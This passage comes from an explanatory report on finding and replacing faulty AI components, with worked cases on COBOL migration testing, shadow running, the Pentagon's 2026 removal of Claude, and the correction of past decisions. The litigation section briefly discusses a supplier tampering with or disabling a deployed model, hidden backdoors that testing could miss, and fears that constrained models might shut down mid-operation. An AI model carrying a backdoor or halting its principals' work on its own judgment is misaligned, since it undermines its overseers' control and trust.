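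American Express tested AI while moving a much larger program, 33,429 lines of production-like COBOL, to Java (Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues, 2026, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*). AI agents proposed tests and repairs, and software with fixed rules accepted or rejected them. That software ran both versions on the same invented inputs, with simulated databases, and compared results such as the output files and the final values of the variables. The work exposed 61 defects in the Java. After the repairs, the two versions agreed on all 849 tests, which covered 78 percent of the COBOL's branches.

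The engineers then checked how reliable that agreement was as evidence by planting 450 faults in the Java, one at a time. The tests caught 214 of them (47.6 percent). They caught every deleted instruction to write a record, wherever a test reached the code. They caught none of the 45 faults in rounding or precision, because the test values rarely fell close enough to a boundary for rounding to matter. The engineers examined 32 of the missed faults and found that 6 were harmless. Even so, the Java could pass all 849 tests and still contain many serious mistakes, including rounding errors that would certainly matter to a company that handles money.

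*AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) proposes having AI write down the old rules before the component is replaced, because implicit rules and unusual cases tend to vanish when a tool only translates the code. No method was best in all eight of the paper's invented scenarios. The extraction can also leave gaps. TechChannel's *Claude Code and COBOL* describes three attempts to extract the rules from real Medicare payment programs, none of which produced any rules for the main payment calculation. A reviewer who read only the list of rules would not have known that anything was missing. A simple program could catch such an omission by checking that every section of the code has at least one rule or a stated reason for having none.

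AI has therefore made translation fast without making it trustworthy. An agent in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* averaged about five minutes per migration, so nearly all the remaining work is checking the result. Hurrying that work is risky. Organisations that rush to patch AI-discovered flaws before hackers exploit them can cause new glitches, as Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

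### Shadow running a learned model

Unlike a COBOL program, a large model contains only weights, with no written rules that a person or an AI can translate. Its replacement is usually a different model with different training, so the two models are bound to disagree somewhere. The organisation has to decide how much disagreement it can accept.

Behavioural equivalence means that the old and new components agree, within a stated tolerance, on the cases that matter. The tolerance might be the same heading on 99 letters in 100 for a model that sorts letters, or a difference of no more than 0.02 for a risk score. It has to suit the programs that use the output. The invented electricity company's recalibrated model ranked the transformers in the same order as before, but its scores changed, so it was not equivalent for a program with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

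The usual way to measure agreement is shadow running, in which each live case goes to both components but the organisation acts only on the old one's output. A program stores the input and both answers, and staff study the disagreements. The new component must not be able to send letters or write to live records. Two programs can easily interfere with each other. At the newspaper, a scheduling mistake made two jobs write to the same file, and the corrupted data later stopped a critical job.

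Suppose the bank compares its table with a new score on 3,000 applicants and finds no disagreements. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The bank can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate of disagreement is below about 0.1 percent, by the same 3/n rule that applies to a random sample of embedded chips. At that limit, the new score would still change about 1,000 decisions in a million. To lower the limit to one in a million, the bank would need about three million cases without a disagreement.

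The limit is much weaker for small groups. If only 30 of the 3,000 applicants were over 70, a perfect result shows only that the disagreement rate for that group is probably below about 10 percent. An organisation worried about a particular group should collect extra cases from it and calculate a separate limit.

The calculation is also valid only if the cases are a random sample of those the component will handle. Two weeks of tenants' letters in July will include hardly any about frozen pipes. American Express can't apply the 3/n rule to its 849 tests, because the agents designed them to reach as much of the code as possible and real transactions would be distributed quite differently. A careful replacement therefore needs characterisation tests to reach rare cases and shadow running to measure common ones.

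With a language model, some disagreement may be noise, because the same model can give different answers to the same letter. The organisation should therefore also run the old model twice on each case. If the old model's two answers differ on 2 percent of letters, a new model whose answers differ from the old model's on 2 percent may be as close a match as possible.

Shadow running is easiest for a held model, because the organisation can keep the old one for as long as it likes. A railway could mount a new camera beside an old one, at some expense. A provider-served model is available only until the provider retires it. A housing office that receives 150 letters a day needs 20 working days to collect 3,000 pairs, which is longer than the two or three weeks' notice that some providers give. If the office has saved its past letters and the old model's answers, it can run the new model on those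 letters at any time.

The comparison can't show what will happen once people act on the new model's output. A hospital that shadow-runs a new warning system will learn which patients the system would have flagged, but not whether nurses would have responded in time. That is a good reason to introduce the new model gradually after shadow running.

Approval procedures can also be an obstacle. *Scenario 6*, an Australian government account, describes a model that sorted citizens' complaints with 85 percent accuracy but never went into service. The agency's rules required extensive documentation and manual approval for even minor code changes, and the model needed frequent updates. Similar rules could delay a replacement while a faulty model stays in use.

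### Deciding which differences are wanted

The bank is replacing the old table because some of its decisions are wrong, so a new score that agreed with it on every applicant would be a failure. But if engineers accept every disagreement as an improvement, they can't notice new faults. The bank therefore has to say in advance which decisions should change and in which direction.

It can do this exactly for a table with three entries. Suppose the bank deletes the 6-point deduction for certain postal districts and keeps the pass mark of 20.

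| Owns a home | Five years in the same job | Outside the listed districts | Inside them, old table | Inside them, new table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 23, loan | 17, refusal | 23, loan |
| Yes | No | 14, refusal | 8, refusal | 14, refusal |
| No | Yes | 9, refusal | 3, refusal | 9, refusal |
| No | No | 0, refusal | −6, refusal | 0, refusal |

Only homeowners with five years in the same job who live in a listed district should get a different decision. If 40 of the 3,000 applicants in the shadow run fit that description, the bank should see exactly 40 disagreements, all of them refusals that become loans, and any other number means something has gone wrong.

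The scores change for all four kinds of applicant inside the districts, including three for whom the decision stays the same. If a marketing program offers savings accounts to anyone who scores over 10, it will start sending offers to homeowners whose scores used to be too low. Somebody has to decide whether that difference is wanted too.

No such table is possible for letters-3, the housing association's model that underrates urgent letters in poor English. The association can still divide its letters into groups and set a different standard for each. It has no complaint about how the old model handles letters in good English, so the replacement may give a different answer on at most 1 percent of them. For letters in poor English, the old model is at fault, so the standard must come from somewhere else. Ferenczi and colleagues make the same point about code, where a team that wants correctness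 needs a specification from outside the old system.

The association could ask experienced staff to mark each letter in poor English as urgent or routine, without showing them either model's answer. Suppose a shadow run covers 3,000 letters, 300 of them in poor English, and staff mark 60 of those 300 as urgent. The old model found 39 of the 60. The new model finds the same 39 and 18 more, and those 18 are changes the association wants. If the models also differ on 12 of the 2,700 letters in good English, and on no other letters in poor English, they disagree on 30 letters in all, or 1 percent.

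A second candidate also disagrees with the old model on 30 letters, but all of them are in good English. Its overall rate is the same, yet it leaves the fault in place and adds up to 30 new mistakes. The association can detect this only by applying the separate standards, both of which the candidate fails, so it should never accept a replacement on the overall rate alone.

Staff can also check whether two of the new model's answers relate to each other as they should, without knowing what the right answers are. For example, they can rewrite a well-written letter in poor English, keeping the facts the same, and check that the model gives both versions the same priority. Programmers call this metamorphic testing. As Ferenczi and colleagues note, it catches only violations of the relationships that someone thought to test. A model that marked every letter as routine would pass, so it helps to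 use the test alongside the staff's own markings, which would expose such a model.

The people responsible for the outcome should set these standards, because a desired difference can leave others worse off. If the association has only enough plumbers for 20 urgent repairs a day, each letter newly marked urgent delays another tenant's repair. The managers may decide that this is fair, but engineers shouldn't make that decision for them by choosing a tolerance.

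The right standard also depends on why the component is being replaced. If the old model has decayed, its replacement should be judged against recent outcomes rather than the old model's answers. If the only objection is to the supplier, as with the 2026 order to remove Claude from US military systems, the users may want a replacement that behaves as much like the old model as possible. They could get close by training it on the old model's answers, but much of its behaviour would then come from the supplier they were trying to drop.

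## A removal order in practice: Claude in US military systems, 2026

On 27 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the military would stop using Claude, Anthropic's language model, within six months. The Pentagon and its contractors then had to find Claude in their own systems and replace it, which makes the order a large practical test of both tasks.

Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon had demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, arguing that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations and that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic.

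American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' products. The best known of these is Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task for the military was to sift through large numbers of intelligence reports (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*).

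### From the announcement to the contractors

Hegseth made the announcement on social media without explaining how to look for the model. The instructions came later, in a series of memos.

| Date in 2026 | Order | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth's announcement | About 27 August |
| 6 March | First memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer | 2 September |
| 2 April | Second memo from the same officer | 29 September |
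| 21 May | Air Force order to carry out the memo | 29 September |
| 9 July | Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to contractors | 1 September, with a report due by 1 August |

The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the military 180 days to remove Claude. Her first memo covered key national security systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative". A unit requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

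Her second memo restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* reports, based on copies of the memos, that the second was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A federal judge had suspended part of the ban a week earlier, which may explain the change.

Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days. The Air Force took 49 days to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. The research laboratory's notice went out 98 days after the second memo, when more than half of the time had passed. Some contractors had heard earlier, but one that first learned of the deadline from this notice had 23 days to find every use of Claude and 54 days to remove it. The laboratory had moved the deadline four weeks earlier to leave time for paperwork and contract changes.

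Civilian agencies moved much faster. President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude at once. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had stopped offering Anthropic's models to its staff. Blocking a chatbot can take minutes, but it doesn't show what else relied on the model. On 2 March the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". Ideally, this would happen before anyone sets a date for switching a model off.

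### A search by questionnaire

The Pentagon relied on contractors to report their own use of Claude through an online form or a signed certificate. An agency asked its prime contractors, the companies it pays directly. They asked their subcontractors, who had to ask their own suppliers.

*DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), July advice to contractors from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes different agencies, and even offices within one agency, sending out forms with different deadlines and wording. Some forms asked only that a contractor tick whether it "does" or "does not" use Anthropic's products on a contract. At least one was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box.

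Prime contractors then wrote their own forms. Some asked whether a subcontractor's suppliers used Claude, whether the subcontractor planned to adopt Anthropic's products, and how soon it could remove them. One type of form required the subcontractor either to certify that a comprehensive audit of its systems and suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or to admit using them and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. A company with several customers could receive several incompatible forms in the same week, so the answers would be hard to combine into one inventory.

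The scope was unclear too. Hegseth had said that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts. Mayer Brown advised contractors to separate three kinds of use: in the contract work, in business systems that support it, and in unrelated commercial work. Some forms covered more than the contract required, and some went to companies whose contracts did not contain the relevant clause.

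A company may not know that a product it has bought uses Claude. For example, a manufacturer of aircraft parts might buy a program that searches maintenance manuals. The program's vendor rents a question-answering service from another company, which sends each question to Claude. Neither the manufacturer's network logs nor its contract would show that Claude is involved. The vendor may not know either, if the service company chooses the model and can change it without notice. Breaking Defense makes the same point about the real search, citing how often software companies subcontract to one another.

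Errors build up quickly in a search of this kind. Suppose a prime contractor has 20 suppliers and each has a 95 percent chance of answering correctly. If their errors are independent, the probability that all 20 answers are right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The prime contractor would then have only about a one-in-three chance of getting accurate answers from every supplier, even though each one is quite reliable. A bill of materials naming the model in each product would have helped, if the vendors kept it up to date.

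Code and documents produced with Claude's help were harder to classify. Some technology companies include Claude in what they sell to the government, and others use it to help create their products. Their trade associations complained in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that there was "no clear guidance" on work that Claude had assisted. The brief supported Anthropic, but the difficulty it describes is real. A program that Claude wrote last year runs without Claude, so removing the program would not reduce the military's dependence on the model. But the contract rules apply to anything a company uses "as part of the performance of" the contract, which could include a programmer's coding assistant.

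Many questionnaires warned that false answers could violate the False Statements Act, a federal criminal law. This gave contractors a reason to check carefully, but also to answer as narrowly as possible. Mayer Brown told its readers not to certify more than they had verified. For Y2K, Congress had instead protected mistaken statements made in good faith. A search for a faulty model would probably work better with similar protection, because a supplier that admits it doesn't know is more useful to an investigator than one that sends a carefully worded denial.

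### Replacing Claude in Maven

The Pentagon knew that it relied heavily on Claude. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official conceded in February, before the ban, that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they might depend on one supplier.

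To replace Claude in Maven, Palantir would have to connect another model and rebuild parts of its software, because prompts and workflows had been built around Claude, a source told Reuters for *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026). In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

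On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the move was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. But the BBC described Maven as the system through which the military had used Claude and wrote that it had "now" had to move to other models, which suggests a much later switch than Michael described.

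Both accounts could be true if Palantir moved Maven's main tasks early and left Claude available for other tasks until the deadline. The accounts could also be based on different definitions of "moved". An organisation might count a system as moved when the new model starts work, when the last user switches over, or when somebody deletes the old model, which is the only one of the three that would satisfy a removal order.

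Michael's 90 percent figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or tasks, and he was speaking about the military's classified systems, so the figure doesn't cover contractors. The last 10 percent may also have been the hardest, just as the agencies slowest to assess their Y2K problems faced most of the cost. Michael also had an interest in reporting success, since he had written the memo that justified the ban. Still, the BBC's report supports his main claim, that the military could finish around the September deadline.

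Michael said relying on a single model was a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies. This makes it easier to drop one, although engineers have to check each important prompt on every model they might switch to. Using several models gives less protection against a fault that many models share, such as the elite-university bias that Facchini found.

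Staff have to adapt too, because instructions that worked with one model may work badly with another. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. These second-hand impressions from the official in charge don't show whether the new models pick out the same facts from an intelligence report as Claude, which a test of behavioural equivalence would measure.

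Two officials who spoke anonymously to Vincent about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, gave more mixed accounts. One had ordered staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once, to force them to learn what the official called "a different skill". The other paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official blamed the platform, which could not run AI agents or work inside an email inbox, so the comparison isn't evidence that the replacement models are worse. It suggests that people lose more time because the AI isn't connected to their tools than because the model changed.

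### Two courts, two answers

While contractors were searching, Anthropic was challenging the ban in two courts, because Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws with separate routes of appeal. One law covers the military's national security systems. The other, from 2018, covers risky suppliers to the federal government as a whole, although the Pentagon had applied it only to its own contracts.

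On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the ban under the first law, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it, and had not given it a proper chance to respond. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had kept quiet. Lin was not persuaded, partly because Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

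The removal continued because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. In early September, Michael said the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation.

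The most useful part of the litigation for an auditor concerns what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. In March, Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, or see the prompts that the military sent. The government did not rebut this evidence, and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

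Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone uses it, but those tests could miss a well-hidden backdoor. The government conceded, however, that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect. The remaining dispute was whether the Pentagon could trust this particular supplier, which no test of the model could have settled.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court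 will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

A win for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to use Claude again, because Lin accepted that the military is free to choose its AI suppliers. But it could lift the restrictions on contractors, some of whom might want Claude back. A record of what they removed and where it had been would help them restore it.

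### If the model had been faulty

The Pentagon's task was easier than most searches for a buried AI component would be. Claude had been in military use for about two years, so many of the people who installed it were presumably still in their jobs. Its maker still existed and had offered to help the military move to another supplier. Everyone knew the name they were looking for. The hypothetical bank, searching for copies of a table from 1987, would have none of these advantages.

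Claude was also easier to disconnect than a model sealed inside a device, such as the invented railway's cameras. It was provider-served in that users reached it over a network, although Anthropic had no access to it on military systems. Engineers could send the same requests to a different model and repair whatever stopped working.

The reason for the removal made a bigger difference. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms and said it could not trust the company, but it had not found that Claude gave wrong answers, so any sufficiently capable model from another supplier would do. If Claude had been faulty, the Pentagon would have had to test each replacement for the same fault and look for models that other companies had trained on Claude's answers. The research laboratory's notice covered products and services "provided by Anthropic", which would not obviously include such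 models.

A fault would also have raised questions about work Claude had already done. In March, Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was using AI to help process about a thousand potential targets a day, with a human still involved. If investigators had discovered that Claude misread a certain kind of intelligence report, removing it by 29 September would have protected only future decisions. Somebody would still have had to find out which earlier decisions relied on the misread reports.

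## Correcting decisions a faulty component has already made

If the hypothetical bank deleted its loan table today, its files would still contain every refusal since 1987. Some of the people it refused would never have gone on to buy a home, and its engineers might be about to train a new scoring model on those files.

The bank therefore has to do more than stop using the table. It can recalculate the old applications with a corrected score to see which decisions would have been different. It can compensate the people it wrongly refused. It can also clean its data by marking or replacing the wrong results wherever another program or a later model uses them. Doing one of these doesn't make the others unnecessary, since a bank could compensate everyone it had wronged and still train its next score on the wrong refusals.

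### The race coefficient in kidney tests

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) describes how well the kidneys filter blood. It is hard to measure directly, so laboratories estimate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. From 1999, the standard US formulas also included whether the patient was Black. The first raised a Black patient's estimate by 21 percent and a later one by 16 percent (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026, *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*). The researchers who introduced the adjustment justified it by saying that Black people had more muscle on average. The formulas were buried AI components because researchers had fitted them to patients' data.

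For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 formula and its 2021 replacement are:

2009: 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age, then × 1.159 if he is Black

2021: 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The first row below comes from *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations* (Miller, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022). The second row applies the same formulas to a sicker patient.

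| Man aged 50 | 2009 formula, Black | 2009 formula, not Black | 2021 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 1.50 | 62 | 54 | 56 |
| Creatinine 3.70 | 21 | 18 | 19 |

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the GFR stays below 60 for more than three months. The new formula puts the first Black patient below that threshold, while the old one did not. The second patient is affected by the transplant rules, under which an adult on the US waiting list starts to build up waiting time at a GFR of 20 or lower. More waiting time improves the chance of getting a kidney. Under the old formula, a Black man with a creatinine of 3.70 had to get sicker, or start dialysis, before his waiting time began.

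The researchers who developed the 2021 formula still had the data behind the earlier one, so they refitted the formula without race. Some laboratories had simply deleted the race coefficient from the old formula, which lowered the estimates for Black patients and left everyone else's unchanged. Miller and colleagues warn that a lower estimate can also do harm, for example if it leads a doctor to give too little of a cancer drug.

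### How fast laboratories switched

The new formula has the same form as the 2009 one, so programmers mostly had to replace the coefficients. Persuading thousands of laboratories to switch was harder. In a 2019 survey that Miller and colleagues cite, only 34 percent of laboratories that reported the estimate were using the 2009 formula. Another 23 percent were using formulas unsuited to modern creatinine tests.

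The 2021 formula spread faster. About 30 percent of laboratories were using it by March 2022, which an official of the College of American Pathologists called much quicker than for many earlier formulas. The share reached 65.8 percent in 2023, according to *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Patients benefited sooner than the share of laboratories alone would show, because two large companies that do much of the country's testing both switched in 2022. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* reports that by late October 2022, the new formula accounted for 70 percent of recent results in one very large database.

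The last laboratories took years to adopt the 2021 formula. NorDx, a laboratory group, switched on 24 June 2025, according to its *Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate (eGFR) Changes* (2025), although it had already taken race out of its older formula. In April 2026 there was still demand for a template letter telling doctors about the switch (National Kidney Foundation of Michigan, *eGFR Calculation and Reporting Changes*, 2026).

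*Retaining Race* opposes the change, arguing that a given estimate meant about the same measured GFR in Black patients as in others under the 2009 formula, but doesn't under the 2021 formula. Creatinine estimates are rough in any case. Miller and colleagues say that 80 to 90 percent of them fall within 30 percent of the measured rate, and the gap between 62 and 56 is much smaller than that margin. The objection still deserves an answer, because a systematic error doesn't cancel out across a group of patients as random errors tend to. One answer is to confirm important results with a second blood marker, cystatin C, which makes the estimate more accurate, but in 2019 only 2 percent of laboratories tested for it themselves.

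### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant lists, banned race-based estimates of kidney function from 27 July 2022. The ban did not correct the waiting times of people already on the list, which might have started years late. From 5 January 2023, OPTN required every kidney transplant hospital to find the Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and to apply for corrections by 3 January 2024. If an old test gave an estimate above 20 with the race coefficient and 20 or below without it, the patient's waiting time would start from the date of that test.

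OPTN could not do this itself. Howell's (2023) *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* notes that OPTN had collected estimates only when they were 20 or lower. It had also never recorded which formula produced them, according to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN. OPTN did have a record of each candidate's race, and its *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* describes a data file listing each hospital's current Black candidates. Hospital staff searched those patients' records for the oldest qualifying result and sent it to OPTN for checking.

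Halfway through the year, hospitals had obtained 6,103 waiting-time corrections, the largest of them 16.4 years, but only 12 of 232 kidney programmes had certified that they had finished. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received corrections, according to a study by Khazanchi and colleagues summarised in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026). The median correction was 1.7 years and the mean was 2.4, for a total of 51,061 years.

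Khazanchi and colleagues found that the policy's start coincided with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. OPTN's two-year review, *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024), is weaker evidence. After the 2022 ban, a Black candidate's chance of a deceased-donor transplant within a year of listing rose from 23.7 to 26.9 percent, but the chance for Asian candidates, who received no corrections, rose about as much, from 18.0 to 21.3 percent.

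Moving one person up a queue moves others down, but the study found no sign that other candidates received fewer transplants, possibly because surgeons were performing more transplants overall. Li counts 49,296 kidney transplants in the two years before the ban and 54,621 in the two years after.

Many of the people whom the formula had delayed got nothing back. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed all 274 patients on the network's list for that hospital:

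| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received a correction | 109 |
| No qualifying test result in the hospital's records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Some of the 104 patients may never have had a qualifying test. Others probably had one at a clinic or dialysis centre whose records Northwestern couldn't see. Obayemi and colleagues also cite reports of clinics erasing old results calculated with the race coefficient, which destroyed the evidence that patients now needed. A laboratory should keep the old values and mark them as superseded, because cleaning the data first can make recalculation impossible.

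Studies at two other hospitals found that 26 percent and 54 percent of patients received corrections, and differences in how hard staff searched may explain part of that gap. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) proposed requiring hospitals to write down which sources they search and tell every candidate the result. These requirements took effect on 10 September 2025, more than two and a half years after the corrections began.

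The policy also covered only people on the waiting list. It could not help patients who had died before 2023, or whose doctors never referred them because the estimate looked too high. Jazmin Evans told The Markup that some people "will probably never know this happened to them" (*Is the patient Black?*, 2025).

### MiDAS and Robodebt

The transplant hospitals had to look for the people affected, but in two well-known cases where automated systems accused people, the accused did much of the searching themselves.

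In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $52 million system that automatically accused people of fraud for about two years. The state later admitted that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that the system had added large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024). The errors emerged as accused people appealed and sued. The agency reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings and concluded that 93 percent were not fraud.

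Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that, according to the agency, about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that a claimant's first loss, such as a seized tax refund, had to fall on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 8,205 people were eligible for the main $20 million settlement and 3,206 filed claims, about 8 percent of those accused. Some of the others had lost no money, and the agency had already repaid some. The lawyers had to set up a website to find eligible people. The settlement received final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began, and payments were due that spring. MIRS reports that the awards exceeded what the state had taken.

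Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual figures, so the scheme often divided the year's income by 26. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. The average is:

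(13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The person therefore appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight they were on benefits, and the government demanded money back unless they could produce old payslips.

Members of an appeals tribunal ruled from 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. Those rulings were not public, and the government neither appealed them nor stopped using averaging. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. The government began refunds in 2020 and cancelled the unpaid debts. In 2021 a judge of that court found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid A$751 million. A first class action added A$112 million in compensation that year, and in September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay a further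 A$475 million.

The refunds were simpler than the kidney corrections because nobody had to work out what each person owed. The government gave up every debt based on averaging, including any that might have been correct. This works when the authority took money and can afford to return it. Transplant hospitals couldn't cancel the queue, so they had to find the right date for each patient.

### What made recalculation possible

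None of these three systems was a modern neural network. The kidney formula was a learned model, but it had only a few coefficients. Robodebt's averaging was ordinary arithmetic, and MiDAS's accusations came from programmed rules.

The calculations were simple, which helped the people who corrected the decisions. Anyone with a calculator can repeat a kidney estimate from 2012 and see how much the race coefficient added. A court could examine averaging as a method, so its reasoning in one case applied to hundreds of thousands of others. A large model has no single line that a judge could strike out, and one bad answer doesn't show that its other answers were bad. Missing records, people who had died or moved away, and officials who ignored early warnings were problems unrelated to the simplicity of the calculations, so an organisation correcting a neural network's decisions should expect them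 too.

The kidney corrections depended on four conditions. Hospitals had stored the inputs, at least for many patients. They had a replacement rule for calculating what the old result should have been. OPTN could list the people who might be affected, and it could require every hospital to act.

None of the four had to be perfect. Doctors still disagreed about the best formula, but OPTN accepted any formula without race, so the disagreement didn't delay the corrections. The obligation made the most difference. Michigan also had its claimants' files, yet much of the redress there went only to people who came forward. Even an obligation gets uneven results if nobody checks the work. The University of Colorado Anschutz reports that only 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year. Many of the rest presumably didn't qualify, but nobody knows how many lacked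 the records.

### A language model that summarised case files

In a hypothetical case, a council used a language model for two years to summarise applications for home care. Officers read the summaries, and sometimes the full files, and made 20,000 decisions, refusing 6,000 applicants. Staff then discovered that the model tended to leave out doctors' letters that came late in a long file.

The council probably has the inputs, provided it can reconstruct each file as it stood on the day, without documents that arrived later. It also needs the original summaries, which it may be unable to reproduce. The law determines how long the council must keep such logs.

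There is no replacement rule for the summaries. A better model could write new ones, but a file has no single correct summary, and a new summary doesn't show what the officer would have decided. The race coefficient changed a number that the rules compared with 20, whereas the summary influenced the officer, who might have read the letter anyway or refused the application for another reason.

The council can still check whether each file contained a doctor's letter that the summary left out. An AI model could do this for all 6,000 refusals in a day or so. If it flags 400, the council can't recalculate those decisions, so officers who had no part in them should decide the cases again from the full files.

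The checking model might miss letters for the same reason the first one did, so staff should read a random sample of the other 5,600 files. If they read 300 and find no omissions, the true rate is probably below about 1 percent (3/300), which could still mean up to 56 people were affected. The council also has to look at applicants who received some care but less than they needed, since they don't appear among the refusals.

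The council has a list of applicants, but no outside body like OPTN is making it act. It should give the 400 their new decisions without their having to ask. Michigan's experience suggests that if the council only wrote to everyone it refused and offered a new decision, many would not reply, and people who need care at home may find replying especially hard.

### When later models learned from the mistakes

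Suppose the invented housing association used letters-3 to label 50,000 old letters, then trained a successor, letters-4, on those labels. The successor has learned to label urgent letters in poor English as routine, and switching off letters-3 does not correct this.

The most reliable remedy is to correct the labels and retrain the model. If a tenth of the 50,000 letters are in poor English, staff have to review only those 5,000 labels. The association can do this only if it knows which labels came from letters-3 and which from its clerks. Retraining a small model on 50,000 letters is cheap, but retraining a very large one from scratch could cost many millions of dollars.

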